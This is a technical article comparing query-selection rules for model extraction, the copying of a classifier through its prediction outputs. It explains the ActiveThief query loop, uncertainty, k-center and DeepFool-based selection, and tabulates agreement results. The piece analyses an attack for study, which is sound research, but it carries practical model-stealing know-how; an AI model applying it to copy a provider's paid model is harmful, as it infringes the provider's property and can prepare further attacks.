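# Uncertainty Sampling, Core-Set Selection and Random Querying Compared for Classifier Extraction

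## How a classifier is copied through queries, and how a saving is measured

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is an attack in which someone who can only send inputs to a machine-learning model and read its outputs uses those outputs to build a copy. Companies that sell predictions over the internet are the obvious victims, since every paying customer has the access the attack needs. Florian Tramèr and colleagues introduced the attack in 2016. In its most common form, the attacker trains a classifier in the ordinary way, using the victim model's outputs as labels. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, gathered 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of which dealt with image classifiers.

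The classifier under attack is the target model, and the copy is the substitute model. The attacker cannot see the target model's weights or training data, but has a pool of unlabelled inputs, such as photographs from the web or sentences from an encyclopedia, and a query budget, the largest number of inputs they may send. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes theft, where the attacker wants to stop paying for the service, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a local copy on which to prepare a further attack, such as inputs that fool the original. Both kinds of attacker want to send few queries, because each query may cost money and sending many may expose them.

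How much money an attacker saves by making fewer queries depends on the price per query. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) compares the cost of querying with the cost of labelling for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, which a commercial service would label for about 2,400 dollars. An attack that needs 20 million queries is cheaper than buying the labels only if each query costs less than 0.00012 dollars, whereas one that needs 3,000 breaks even at 80 cents a query. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) listed Amazon's price for an online prediction at the time as 0.0001 dollars. At that price, halving a budget of 10,000 queries saves fifty cents. Saving a few thousand queries is therefore worth real effort mainly where the provider charges far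 more, limits the rate of queries or watches for abuse.

### The query loop

The usual proposal for saving queries comes from active learning, a form of training in which the learner chooses which examples get labeled. Chandrasekaran and colleagues formally set out the parallel between active learning and model extraction. An active learner sends an input to an "oracle" that knows the right labels and uses the answer to decide what to ask next. The same procedure is an extraction attack when the target model serves as the oracle.

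The simplest case in which choosing queries helps is one where the inputs are points on a line and the target model answers "no" to the left of some threshold and "yes" to the right. A binary search halves the uncertain stretch with every query, so ten queries locate the threshold to within about a thousandth of the line. Ten points drawn at random leave, on average, about a sixth of the line uncertain. More generally, the number of queries needed to get the error down to ε grows like log(1/ε) for binary search and like 1/ε for random points. An image classifier has no such line to search, and only experiments can show how much of this advantage remains in thousands of dimensions.

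Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ActiveThief*, gave the loop for neural networks a clear early form:

1. The attacker draws a seed set from the pool at random, since there is no substitute model yet to guide the choice.
2. The attacker sends these inputs to the target model and records the answers.
3. The attacker trains the substitute model on all the answers collected so far.
4. The attacker runs the substitute model over the rest of the pool. This uses up no queries, and it gives a full set of class probabilities for every remaining input, even if the target model returns only a class name.
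5. A selection rule turns those predictions into scores and picks the next batch, which goes to the target model as in step 2.

Each cycle of selecting, querying and retraining is a round, and the loop stops when the budget runs out. Pal and colleagues set aside 20% of the budget for a validation set, which they used to decide when to stop training, and 10% for the seed set. A budget of 20,000 queries is therefore split into 4,000 for validation, 2,000 for the seed set and ten batches of 1,400. They trained the substitute model from scratch in every round.

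Random querying is the same procedure without steps 4 and 5. A random draw doesn't depend on the substitute model, so there is no reason to spread it over rounds, and Pal and colleagues ran their random baseline in a single round. The comparison is still fair in this respect because the last substitute model in the loop also starts from scratch and learns from the same number of answers. The selection rule takes more computation because every round requires a fresh training run and a pass over the pool.

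### A labeller that is itself a model

Active learning grew up around human annotators, and several things change when a model takes their place.

A person labelling an example usually gives one class name. A target model may return only that, called a hard label, or the full vector of class probabilities, called a soft label. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) also lists intermediate outputs, such as the top class with its confidence score, or the scores of the few likeliest classes. The type of output matters to any comparison of selection rules, because a soft label gives information about every class from a single query.

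The target model is also consistent. Human annotators may disagree about a blurred photograph or change their minds, but an undefended classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, even when that answer is wrong, so repeating a query is a waste. An attacker who wants an exact copy can train on the wrong answers, because the copy should reproduce them. If the attacker only wants a classifier that works, those answers are labelling errors that repeated queries won't expose.

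The pool of examples also differs from that of ordinary active learning, where the examples nearly always belong to the classes in question. An attacker may not have such data, and a traffic-sign classifier will name a traffic sign even when shown a dog, so some classes may hardly ever appear among the answers. Pal and colleagues saw an extreme case of this when they queried with random noise. The target models rarely predicted many of the labels, and the substitute models failed to learn them. After 100,000 noise queries to a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier, the copy matched it on 10.62% of test images, about the same as guessing. Natural images of unrelated subjects work far better.

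An attacker does not need a pool. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that extraction most closely matches the branch of active learning in which the learner makes up its own inputs. Such inputs can confuse a human annotator, but a model can still label them. A fixed pool helps the experimenter, though, because random querying and every selection rule then choose from the same inputs.

### Agreement and accuracy

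Two measures describe how good the copy is. Let *f* be the target model, *f̂* the substitute model, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ the inputs of a test set and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ their true classes. Then

agreement = (number of test inputs with *f̂*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*ᵢ)) / *n*

accuracy = (number of test inputs with *f̂*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ) / *n*

Many papers call agreement "fidelity". Agreement compares a copy's predictions with the target model's, while accuracy compares them with the true labels, so the two measures can rank a pair of copies in opposite orders. Suppose the target model classifies eight of ten test images correctly. A copy that repeats both of the target's mistakes and adds one of its own has 90% agreement and 70% accuracy. A second copy that classifies all ten images correctly has 80% agreement and 100% accuracy. A thief should prefer the second copy, but the first is better for reconnaissance.

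This happens with real networks too. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 93.61% accurate, using 45,000 images and a substitute model pretrained on another large image collection. The copy's accuracy was 96.67%, higher than the target's, but it agreed with the target on only 93.50% of the test images. It matched the target on 98.44% of the images the target had classified correctly and on 21.13% of those the target had misclassified.

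Agreement also tends to stop short of 100%, whatever the queries. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained substitute models on the same labelled Fashion-MNIST clothing images, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The models agreed on about 93.4% of test images. With both fixed, tiny variations in the graphics hardware's arithmetic still limited agreement to 93.7%. The limit depends on the task and the target, and Oliynyk and colleagues reached 96.84% against a more accurate CIFAR-10 model. Close to such a limit, no selection rule can improve much on random querying.

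The attacker cannot observe either figure, because the test set comes from the target model's own task. They can only check agreement on inputs held back from their own pool, which can be very misleading. In one of the same team's attacks with 10,000 computer-generated images, agreement was 92.38% on held-back images of that kind and 73.40% on real test photographs. An attacker therefore usually could not tell when a copy had reached 80% agreement, though experimenters can.

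### Point gain and query saving

There are two ways to state the advantage of a selection rule. The point gain fixes the number of queries and compares the results: if random querying gives 70% agreement at 10,000 queries and the rule gives 72%, the gain is two points. The query saving fixes the result and compares the queries. With n_rule and n_random the numbers of queries that each needs to reach the same level,

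query saving = 1 − n_rule / n_random

A saving of 0.5 means that the rule needs half as many queries. A negative saving means that random querying needs fewer.

Claims about efficiency concern savings, but most experiments report gains. Converting a gain to a saving requires the random curve, which is the results of random querying at a series of budgets, because the same gain can correspond to very different savings. In an invented example, a rule beats random querying by two points at 10,000 queries on each of two tasks. On the first task, random querying is still improving by two points per 1,000 queries, so it needs 11,000 queries to match the rule's result at 10,000, and the saving is 1 − 10,000/11,000, or 9%. On the second, random querying has slowed to two points per 10,000 queries, so it needs 20,000 to match that result, and the saving is 50%.

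If the random curve is roughly straight over this stretch, the saving has a simple formula. Let *g* be the point gain, *n* the number of queries and *s* the points that random querying adds per extra query. Random querying needs *g*/*s* more queries to gain the same *g* points, so the saving is *g* / (*g* + *sn*). The two cases above give 2/(2 + 20) and 2/(2 + 2).

The same gain in agreement can mean different query savings, because random querying improves at different rates on different datasets. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, random querying on CIFAR-10 rose from 68.93% agreement at 15,000 queries to 71.38% at 20,000. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rose from 95.19% to 95.90% between the same budgets and reached 97.48% at 25,000. If a selection rule were two percentage points better than random at 15,000 queries on both datasets, linear interpolation between the measured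 budgets would give a saving of about 21% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on MNIST. If the two-point gain on MNIST came at 20,000 queries instead, the saving would be at least a third, but its exact size would be unknown because random querying did not reach that level within the 30,000 queries tested.

Agreement under random querying can also fall as queries are added. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the same experiments gave random querying 78.79% agreement at 15,000 queries, 74.70% at 20,000 and 80.71% at 25,000. Agreement rises above 78%, drops below it and rises above it again, so a saving computed at that level would depend a good deal on noise between runs.

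Under either measure, a saving should count the queries an attack needed rather than its query budget. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the budget is only an upper limit, and an attack may stop improving well before reaching it. The two attacks being compared must also differ only in their selection rule. Shafran and colleagues describe an attack by the attacker's data from the target's own domain, the attacker's other data and the policy for choosing queries. They note that published attacks vary all three at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a better score. The training method can have a larger effect than all of these. When Jagielski and colleagues used a technique that also learns from the unqueried part of the pool, 250 queries gave a more accurate CIFAR-10 copy than 4,000 queries with ordinary training, a saving of at least 93.75% without active learning.

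Research on active learning in general has the same gap between gains and savings. Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026), in *The Speed-up Factor*, reviewed 306 papers that tested selection methods and found 169 that compared final performance at a fixed budget, against 26 that compared the budget needed for a fixed performance. They propose a single number for the whole curve. One fits the same type of rising curve to the results of the rule and of random querying, letting only the horizontal scale *b* differ between them, and takes the ratio:

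speed-up factor = b_rule / b_random

This factor estimates the number of queries the rule needs as a fraction of the number random sampling needs, so it corresponds to one minus the query saving. Despite the name, a smaller factor is better. A factor of 1.1 means the rule needs 10% more labels than random sampling. The factor was above 1 in one of their own test cases, a form of uncertainty sampling on a small set of photographs.

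The measure assumes that the ratio stays about the same at every level of performance. Kath and colleagues found this roughly true on ordinary labelled data, but they did not test extraction attacks. They advise against using the factor when the curves go up and down, or before performance has risen about 20 to 30% of the way from its starting level to its ceiling. The factor also leaves out the seed set, which the attacker must obtain through queries too. If a rule needs 7,000 chosen queries where random querying needs 14,000, the factor is 0.5. If both also use 6,000 seed and validation queries, the totals are 13,000 and 20,000, and the attacker saves 35%.

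## How each selection rule chooses its queries

In step 5 of the query loop, a selection rule takes the unqueried part of the pool, the current substitute model and a batch size *k*, and returns the *k* inputs to send next. The rules below choose these inputs using a score or a distance computed from the substitute model.

The selection rules can choose very different queries from the same pool, as a toy example shows. Suppose there are three classes and the attacker has queried one input, to which the substitute model assigns the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). Inputs A, B, C, E and F remain in the pool, and the attacker has two queries left.

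### Uncertainty sampling

Lewis and Gale named uncertainty sampling in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994). Their classifier estimated the probability that a news headline belonged to a given category. In each round, they added the labels of four headlines with estimates close to 0.5 and retrained the classifier. They reported needing up to 500 times fewer labelled headlines than with random sampling. However, the rarest categories covered at most about one headline in a thousand, so a random sample of 500 could easily contain no examples of such a category, which left unusual room for improvement.

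With more than two classes there are several ways to score uncertainty. Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that the substitute model gives to class *j*, and let *p*_max and *p*_next be the largest and second-largest of these probabilities. The three common scores are

least confidence = 1 − *p*_max

margin = *p*_max − *p*_next

entropy = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

The attacker queries the *k* inputs with the highest least-confidence score, the lowest margin or the highest entropy. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when every class is equally likely. With two classes the three scores always rank inputs in the same order. With three they can disagree, as they do on the toy pool:

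| Input | Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 1.099 |
| B | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 1.098 |
| C | 0.50, 0.495, 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.721 |
| E | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.394 |
| F | 0.04, 0.04, 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.334 |

For C, the entropy is −(0.50 ln 0.50 + 0.495 ln 0.495 + 0.005 ln 0.005) = 0.347 + 0.348 + 0.026 = 0.721.

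Entropy and least confidence both select A and B, for which the substitute model gives nearly identical outputs. Margin selects C and A. The substitute model rates classes 1 and 2 almost equally likely for C, so the target model's answer should help place the boundary between them. Entropy ranks C only third because class 3 has very little probability.

All three scores take little compute because the attacker already has the probabilities from step 4 of the loop and only needs to calculate one number per input and sort the results. Pal and colleagues used entropy for their uncertainty rule.

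### Greedy k-center

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed ignoring uncertainty and choosing a batch that covers the pool. They called this core-set selection, a core-set being a small subset on which a model learns about as well as it would on everything. The quantity to minimise is the covering radius, δ, which is the distance from the worst-covered input in the pool to the nearest queried input:

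δ = max over pool inputs *i* of ( min over queried inputs *j* of distance(*i*, *j*) )

The reason for shrinking it is a bound on the model's loss, meaning the penalty that training tries to reduce. If the model fits the queried inputs perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − γ its average loss over the whole pool is at most

δ(λ₁ + λ₂*LC*) + √(*L*² ln(1/γ) / 2*n*)

λ₁ limits how fast the loss can change as the input changes, and λ₂ does the same for the true class probabilities. *L* is the largest possible loss, *C* is the number of classes and *n* is the size of the pool. The second term becomes negligible in a large pool. The number of queries does not appear in the bound, so an extra answer improves it only by reducing the radius. The bound also loosens as the number of classes grows, and Sener and Savarese use this to explain why their method helped less with 100 classes than with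 ten.

In an extraction attack, this bound is better treated as a motivation for the attacker's rule than as a guarantee. If the target model returns hard labels, the "true" class probabilities jump between 0 and 1 at every decision boundary, so no finite λ₂ can satisfy the bound's assumptions. The bound also concerns loss on the pool, whereas the attacker cares about the target model's task, which may involve quite different images.

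Finding the batch with the smallest possible radius is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known that always works. Sener and Savarese therefore start from a greedy algorithm:

1. For every unqueried input, find the distance to the nearest queried input.
2. Add the input with the largest such distance to the batch, and treat it as queried from now on.
3. Update the distances and repeat until the batch holds *k* inputs.

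The algorithm does not need the target model's answer between picks, so the whole batch can go out at once. In the toy pool, using distances between probability vectors, F is farthest from the queried input, with a squared distance of 0.86² + 0.01² + 0.87² = 1.497. The squared distances for both picks are:

| Input | To the queried input | To F | To the nearer of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.470 | 0.522 | 0.470 |
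| B | 0.454 | 0.540 | 0.454 |
| C | 0.360 | 1.256 | 0.360 |
| E | 1.445 | 1.497 | 1.445 |
| F | 1.497 | – | – |

After F, the farthest input is E, so the k-center rule selects the two inputs that rank last on every uncertainty score. The model confidently assigns both to classes that the queried input does not represent.

The covering radius falls from 1.22, the distance to F, to 0.69, the distance from A to the original query. Querying C and F would have lowered it further, to 0.61, but the greedy radius is never more than twice the best one. To see why, suppose the greedy algorithm ends with radius *r*, so that some input *z* is still at distance *r* from its nearest query. The *k* chosen inputs and *z* must all be at least *r* from one another and from the earlier queries, because each pick was the farthest input available at the time. The best batch of *k* has to cover these *k* + 1 inputs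 too. If the nearest query to any of them is an earlier one, the best radius is at least *r*. Otherwise, two of them share the same nearest new query, and since they are at least *r* apart, one of them is at least *r*/2 from it.

Each pick requires one new distance for every remaining input. Choosing 1,400 inputs from a pool of 100,000 therefore takes about 140 million distance calculations, plus the distances to inputs already queried. Sener and Savarese timed the selection of 5,000 images from a set of 50,000, with 10,000 already labelled. Computing the distances took 104 seconds, and making the greedy picks took 2 seconds.

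They then ran an exact optimiser for another 244 seconds to improve the greedy answer, searching for a feasible radius between the greedy one and half of it. This version could leave up to one in 10,000 of the unlabelled images uncovered, so that a few outliers would not determine the batch, and it was slightly more accurate than the greedy version. Pal and colleagues adopted only the greedy part, which has no allowance for outliers.

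### Distances between features or between probabilities

Sener and Savarese measured distance between the activations of the network's final fully connected layer, which are internal features computed from the image. Pal and colleagues measured it between the substitute model's probability vectors, as in the toy example, so covering the pool meant covering the range of the model's predictions rather than the range of internal features.

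The distance between two probability vectors reaches its maximum of √2, about 1.41, only when the model is certain of a different class for each input. The earliest k-center picks therefore tend to be inputs that the model confidently assigns to poorly represented classes. Once the attacker has queried a confident example of every class, the farthest possible vector is the one that gives all classes equal probability, so k-center starts to select uncertain inputs. It then resembles uncertainty sampling with the duplicates removed. In the toy pool, the third query would go to A, the input with the highest entropy, and the fourth to C. B would come last because it is so close to A.

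Measuring distances between predicted probabilities misses variety within each class. A close-up of a tabby and a distant black cat are practically the same point if the substitute model gives both a probability of 0.98 for "cat", though their features may be far apart. If the model is confidently wrong about a whole group of such photographs, these distances give no reason to query any of them.

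The factor-two guarantee still holds after the change, because it applies to any distance metric. The argument for a small radius is weaker, because it depends on nearby inputs having similar correct answers. That is a reasonable assumption for good features, but much less so for the outputs of a poorly trained substitute model, which may give the same probabilities to inputs that the target model would label differently.

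### DeepFool and DFAL

An input close to a decision boundary needs only a small change to receive a different label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced a fast method for estimating the smallest such change. For a linear classifier with two classes, which labels an input by the sign of *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, the answer is exact. The shortest route to the boundary is a perpendicular step

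*r* = −*f*(*x*) *w* / ‖*w*‖²

whose length is |*f*(*x*)| / ‖*w*‖. A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool approximates it by a linear classifier around the current point, takes a step and tries again. With several classes, the procedure is:

1. For each class other than the original label, compute the gap between the score of the original class and the score of that class.
2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient, which measures how fast the gap changes as the input changes. This estimates the distance to the boundary with that class.
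3. Move the input to the nearest estimated boundary.
4. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise repeat from the new point.

In the original experiments, the final change was 2% longer than the calculated one to make sure the input crossed the boundary. The procedure usually needed fewer than three steps. It isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change, so the length it returns may overstate an input's true distance from the boundary.

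DeepFool differs from the margin score mainly in that it divides the score gap by the length of the gradient. Suppose one input has a score gap of 1 and a gradient of length 10, while another has a gap of 0.5 and a gradient of length 1. The second has the smaller gap, but its estimated distance to the boundary is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the first. Calculating gradients requires access to a model's weights, which the attacker has because DeepFool runs on the substitute model.

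Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, turned this into the selection rule DFAL. DFAL draws a random set of candidates from the pool, runs DeepFool on each and queries the *k* candidates that needed the smallest changes. It then adds each queried input and its altered copy to the training set with the same label, so one label provides two training examples.

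These copies make it harder to judge the selection rule. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Ducoffe and Precioso needed 1,210 labels with DFAL to come within half a percentage point of the accuracy of training on the full set, and 1,810 with core-set selection. But the copies brought DFAL's training set to 2,410 examples, while core-set selection used no copies, so some of DFAL's advantage may come from the extra training data.

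Pal and colleagues kept DFAL's selection rule, running DeepFool on every input in the pool, but trained only on the unaltered inputs they had queried. Leaving out the altered copies makes sense in an extraction attack because the target model might label an image and its barely altered copy differently, even though a person would give both the same label. Pal and colleagues did not use DFAL on text, since a sentence has no simple equivalent of a tiny change in pixel values.

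DFAL requires the most computation of these rules, because each DeepFool step needs gradients for all the classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that DeepFool took 220 milliseconds per image for a small CIFAR-10 network and 1.1 seconds for a larger one, on a 2015 laptop without graphics acceleration. At the lower figure, a pool of 100,000 images would take about six hours per round. Newer hardware greatly reduces this time, but DFAL still requires many times more computation than a single pass over the pool.

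Ducoffe and Precioso present DFAL as faster than core-set selection. Choosing ten images from 800 took them 127 seconds with DFAL and at least 785 seconds with core-set selection, but their core-set runs included the exact optimiser. An attacker who uses only the greedy k-center algorithm avoids that extra computation, which probably makes k-center faster than DFAL.

### DFAL followed by k-center

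In *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an early version of the ActiveThief work, Pal, Gupta and colleagues used DFAL to shortlist inputs near the boundary and k-center to choose the batch from that shortlist. They reasoned that DFAL selects inputs that should each be informative but does nothing to stop them from resembling one another, while k-center spreads the batch out without checking that any single input is worth querying.

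In each round, DFAL shortlists as many inputs as the total query budget, and k-center selects queries from that shortlist. With a budget of 20,000, DFAL narrows a pool of about 100,000 inputs to 20,000, and k-center selects 1,400 of them. This takes as much computation as DFAL plus a k-center search over the shortlist.

The toy pool lacks the gradients that DFAL needs, so entropy is used here instead. The three inputs with the highest entropy are A, B and C, which form the shortlist. K-center first selects A, which is farthest from the queried input. It selects C next, because C is at a squared distance of 0.158 from its nearest queried neighbour and B is at only 0.0002. The attacker no longer queries both A and B. But E and F never reach the k-center stage, and the batch contains no likely example of class 3.

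The length of the shortlist determines which of the two stages matters more. To save time, Oliynyk and colleagues cut it to twice the batch size and split the pool into smaller parts, so that each round searched only one of them. K-center then rejects only half of the inputs that DFAL proposes. If the attacker's budget is large compared with the pool, DFAL also rejects very little. For example, suppose the pool has 45,000 images and the budget is 20,000, of which 2,000 go to the seed set. The remaining 43,000 images are divided evenly among the rounds. The attacker has 18,000 images left to choose, so the shortlists contain 36,000 in total, and DFAL excludes only about one image in six. Two attacks that both use "DFAL plus k-center" can therefore apply quite different rules.

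### How the rules fail

Uncertainty sampling and DFAL score each input separately. If the pool has fifty nearly identical photographs close to a boundary, all fifty get good scores, and the attacker may send all of them and learn little more than from one. Sending one query per round would largely solve this, because retraining after the first answer would change the other scores. Lewis and Gale considered this ideal but used batches of four. They took two headlines from each side of the 0.5 mark, so that normally no more than half a batch could be exact duplicates. Retraining a neural network after every answer is impractical, and a single answer would barely change it, so attackers select hundreds or thousands of inputs at a time.

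Better estimates of uncertainty may not help much with this. Sener and Savarese tested a rule that selected images with probability proportional to the model's actual loss on them, which no real learner could use because it requires all the labels in advance. Random sampling still gave better accuracy. A plot of 1,000 selected CIFAR images showed large areas of the data with no queries, and they attribute the rule's poor result to the similarity of images within a batch. Another possible explanation is that some images with a high loss are bad training examples.

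*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) supports that second explanation with a study of systems that answer questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, a wide variety of active learning methods failed to beat random selection. The methods favoured groups of examples that the models could not learn, such as questions that required outside knowledge or reading text in the image. Active learning became markedly more efficient as the number of such examples in the pool fell.

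Extraction differs in that the labels come from another classifier, so a substitute model with a similar design could in principle learn the target's answer to any input, however strange. The more likely problem is that these answers are irrelevant to the images on which the attacker wants the two models to agree.

K-center has its own problem with outliers, because it selects the input least like anything queried so far. It may first choose a corrupted image with extreme features, and the classifier's output for that image may reveal nothing about any other. Measuring distances between probability vectors reduces this problem, because no two inputs can be more than √2 apart. This is an advantage of the version that Pal and colleagues used, since they left out the outlier allowance.

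Every rule except random querying also depends on the substitute model, which is least accurate when the attacker makes the first choices. This can make early choices worse than random ones. In Ducoffe and Precioso's experiments with ordinary labelled data, a small network trained on 100 labelled MNIST digits reached 58.0% accuracy using entropy and 77.6% using random sampling. At 1,000 labels, entropy was slightly ahead, 96.4% to 95.3%. On the easier task of telling shoes from handbags, entropy had no early deficit with the same network. DFAL was ahead of random sampling on MNIST even at 100 labels, although it relied on a model trained on equally few labels. The altered copies may have helped here too.

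A larger seed set makes the first scores more reliable, but it leaves fewer queries for the selection rule. The scores can still be unreliable, because neural networks can be very confident about inputs they misclassify, and an uncertainty rule will pass over those inputs.

The toy example makes k-center look better in this respect than it is. A substitute model trained on only one answer, from class 1, would have no basis for giving E and F probabilities of 0.90 and 0.92 for the other classes. If the seed set contains no answers from some class, the substitute model will probably give that class a low probability for every input, leaving k-center on probability vectors with no confident prediction of that class to select. K-center is better at balancing classes that the substitute model has begun to learn than at discovering new ones.

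The remaining failure comes from inputs that belong to none of the target model's classes, such as the dog shown to a traffic-sign classifier. The substitute model may spread its probability over many signs, which gives the photograph high entropy even though it is nowhere near a real borderline between two signs. If most of the pool consists of such images, entropy sampling can use much of the query budget on them. Margin sampling is somewhat less prone to this because it also favours inputs like C, where two classes have similar probabilities and the rest are unlikely. But a nearly flat vector like A's also has a small margin, and a small change to the input may flip its label, so neither margin nor DFAL reliably filters out these images.

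K-center does not filter out these images either. When it compares probability vectors, it selects images with flat predictions once it has covered the confident ones. When it compares features, it may select a dog image early because nothing in the seed set looks like it. The target model's output for a dog image is still part of its behaviour, and learning it could improve the copy a little. Random querying also sends such images, but only in proportion to their share of the pool.

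## What ActiveThief found on image and text classifiers

In ActiveThief, Pal and colleagues compared random querying with uncertainty sampling, k-center, DFAL, and DFAL followed by k-center. They reported each method's agreement at five budgets, so readers can calculate query savings as well as point gains, although the paper gives no figures for savings.

### Targets, pools and budgets

Three of the six target models classified images: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and 43 kinds of German traffic sign (GTSRB). The other three classified text. Two labelled film reviews as positive or negative (MR and IMDB), and one sorted news items by topic (AG News).

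The attacker had no data from any of these tasks. The image pool held 120,000 shrunken photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and the text pool held about 89,000 sentences from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Pal and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10 as the image pool, but left out the results because agreement was consistently worse. The text pool was an especially poor match for IMDB, whose reviews average 237 words, compared with 20 for an MR text and 32 for an AG News item (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, *Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF*).

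The budgets ran from 10,000 to 30,000 queries in steps of 5,000. The target models returned hard labels, although soft labels gave better copies in a separate test. Every selection rule except random querying ran for ten rounds. Validation and the seed set took up 30% of the budget, so the selection rule chose only the other 70% of the inputs. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting validation queries in the budget, as Pal and colleagues did here, because the attacker has to pay for them too.

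The substitute model always had the same architecture as the target. For images this was a convolutional network with 12 convolutional layers, small by today's standards. Pal and colleagues gave the attacker this advantage so that a badly chosen architecture could not obscure the effect of the selection rule. They tested mismatched architectures only in attacks that queried the whole pool, where there is nothing to select. The effect of a mismatch varied. On CIFAR-10, a substitute with one extra block of layers agreed with the target 81.80% of the time, compared with 81.57% for one with the same architecture. When the target was a small traffic-sign classifier, agreement fell from 95.02% with the same architecture to 86.88% with the largest one. These experiments don't show whether the selection rules keep their advantage when the architectures differ.

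### Agreement and average gains

The percentages below show how often the copy agreed with the target on the target's test set after the last round. The two DFAL columns are blank for text because Pal and colleagues did not use those rules there.

| Target | Queries | Random | Uncertainty | K-center | DFAL | DFAL + k-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 91.64 | 94.64 | 95.80 | 95.75 | 95.40 |
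| | 15,000 | 95.19 | 97.43 | 95.66 | 95.59 | 97.64 |
| | 20,000 | 95.90 | 96.77 | 96.47 | 96.84 | 97.65 |
| | 25,000 | 97.48 | 97.29 | 97.81 | 97.74 | 97.60 |
| | 30,000 | 97.36 | 97.38 | 97.95 | 97.80 | 98.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 63.75 | 63.36 | 64.20 | 62.49 | 61.52 |
| | 15,000 | 68.93 | 69.45 | 70.95 | 68.37 | 71.14 |
| | 20,000 | 71.38 | 72.99 | 72.97 | 71.52 | 73.47 |
| | 25,000 | 75.33 | 74.22 | 74.71 | 77.41 | 74.23 |
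| | 30,000 | 76.82 | 76.75 | 78.26 | 77.00 | 78.36 |
| GTSRB | 10,000 | 67.72 | 67.30 | 70.89 | 72.71 | 70.79 |
| | 15,000 | 77.71 | 73.92 | 81.03 | 79.44 | 79.55 |
| | 20,000 | 79.49 | 80.07 | 83.59 | 83.43 | 84.29 |
| | 25,000 | 82.14 | 83.61 | 85.81 | 84.41 | 85.41 |
| | 30,000 | 83.84 | 85.49 | 85.93 | 83.98 | 86.71 |
| MR | 10,000 | 76.45 | 77.19 | 77.12 | – | – |
| | 15,000 | 78.24 | 80.39 | 81.24 | – | – |
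| | 20,000 | 79.46 | 81.24 | 81.96 | – | – |
| | 25,000 | 81.33 | 84.15 | 83.95 | – | – |
| | 30,000 | 82.36 | 83.49 | 83.96 | – | – |
| IMDB | 10,000 | 71.67 | 73.48 | 77.67 | – | – |
| | 15,000 | 78.79 | 78.12 | 78.96 | – | – |
| | 20,000 | 74.70 | 81.78 | 80.24 | – | – |
| | 25,000 | 80.71 | 82.10 | 81.58 | – | – |
| | 30,000 | 79.23 | 82.17 | 82.90 | – | – |
| AG News | 10,000 | 74.51 | 75.47 | 75.87 | – | – |
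| | 15,000 | 80.39 | 82.08 | 79.63 | – | – |
| | 20,000 | 82.76 | 83.47 | 84.21 | – | – |
| | 25,000 | 83.97 | 84.96 | 84.97 | – | – |
| | 30,000 | 84.20 | 87.04 | 85.96 | – | – |

Pal and colleagues conclude that choosing queries carefully pays off, since on no dataset did random querying beat all the other rules. That is a lenient test, because random querying has to beat two or four competitors at once. Subtracting the random column from each of the others and averaging over the five budgets gives a better idea of the size of the effect. These averages are calculations from the table, in percentage points:

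| Target | Uncertainty | K-center | DFAL | DFAL + k-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| GTSRB | −0.10 | 3.27 | 2.61 | 3.17 |
| All images | 0.40 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 1.82 |
| MR | 1.72 | 2.08 | – | – |
| IMDB | 2.51 | 3.25 | – | – |
| AG News | 1.44 | 0.96 | – | – |
| All text | 1.89 | 2.10 | – | – |

K-center is the most reliable of the rules. It did worse than random querying in one of the 15 image settings (CIFAR-10 at 25,000 queries) and one of the 15 text settings (AG News at 15,000). Uncertainty sampling did worse than random querying in six image settings and one text setting.

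If k-center were no better than random querying, it would win 14 or more of 15 comparisons only about once in 2,000 tries. Uncertainty sampling won nine on images, and a strategy no better than random querying would win at least that many about 30% of the time. These odds assume the 15 settings are independent, but they are not quite, because the five budgets for each task share a target model and a pool. Even so, the results are fairly strong evidence that k-center helps on images and almost no evidence that uncertainty sampling does.

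The number of classes may partly explain why uncertainty sampling did better on text. With two classes, as in MR and IMDB, an input with high entropy has to be close to the substitute model's only decision boundary. With the 43 traffic signs in GTSRB, high entropy may just mean that a photograph looks like none of them, and uncertainty sampling had its worst result there, 3.79 points below random at 15,000 queries. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because uncertainty sampling beat random by more than a point on MNIST, which has ten classes.

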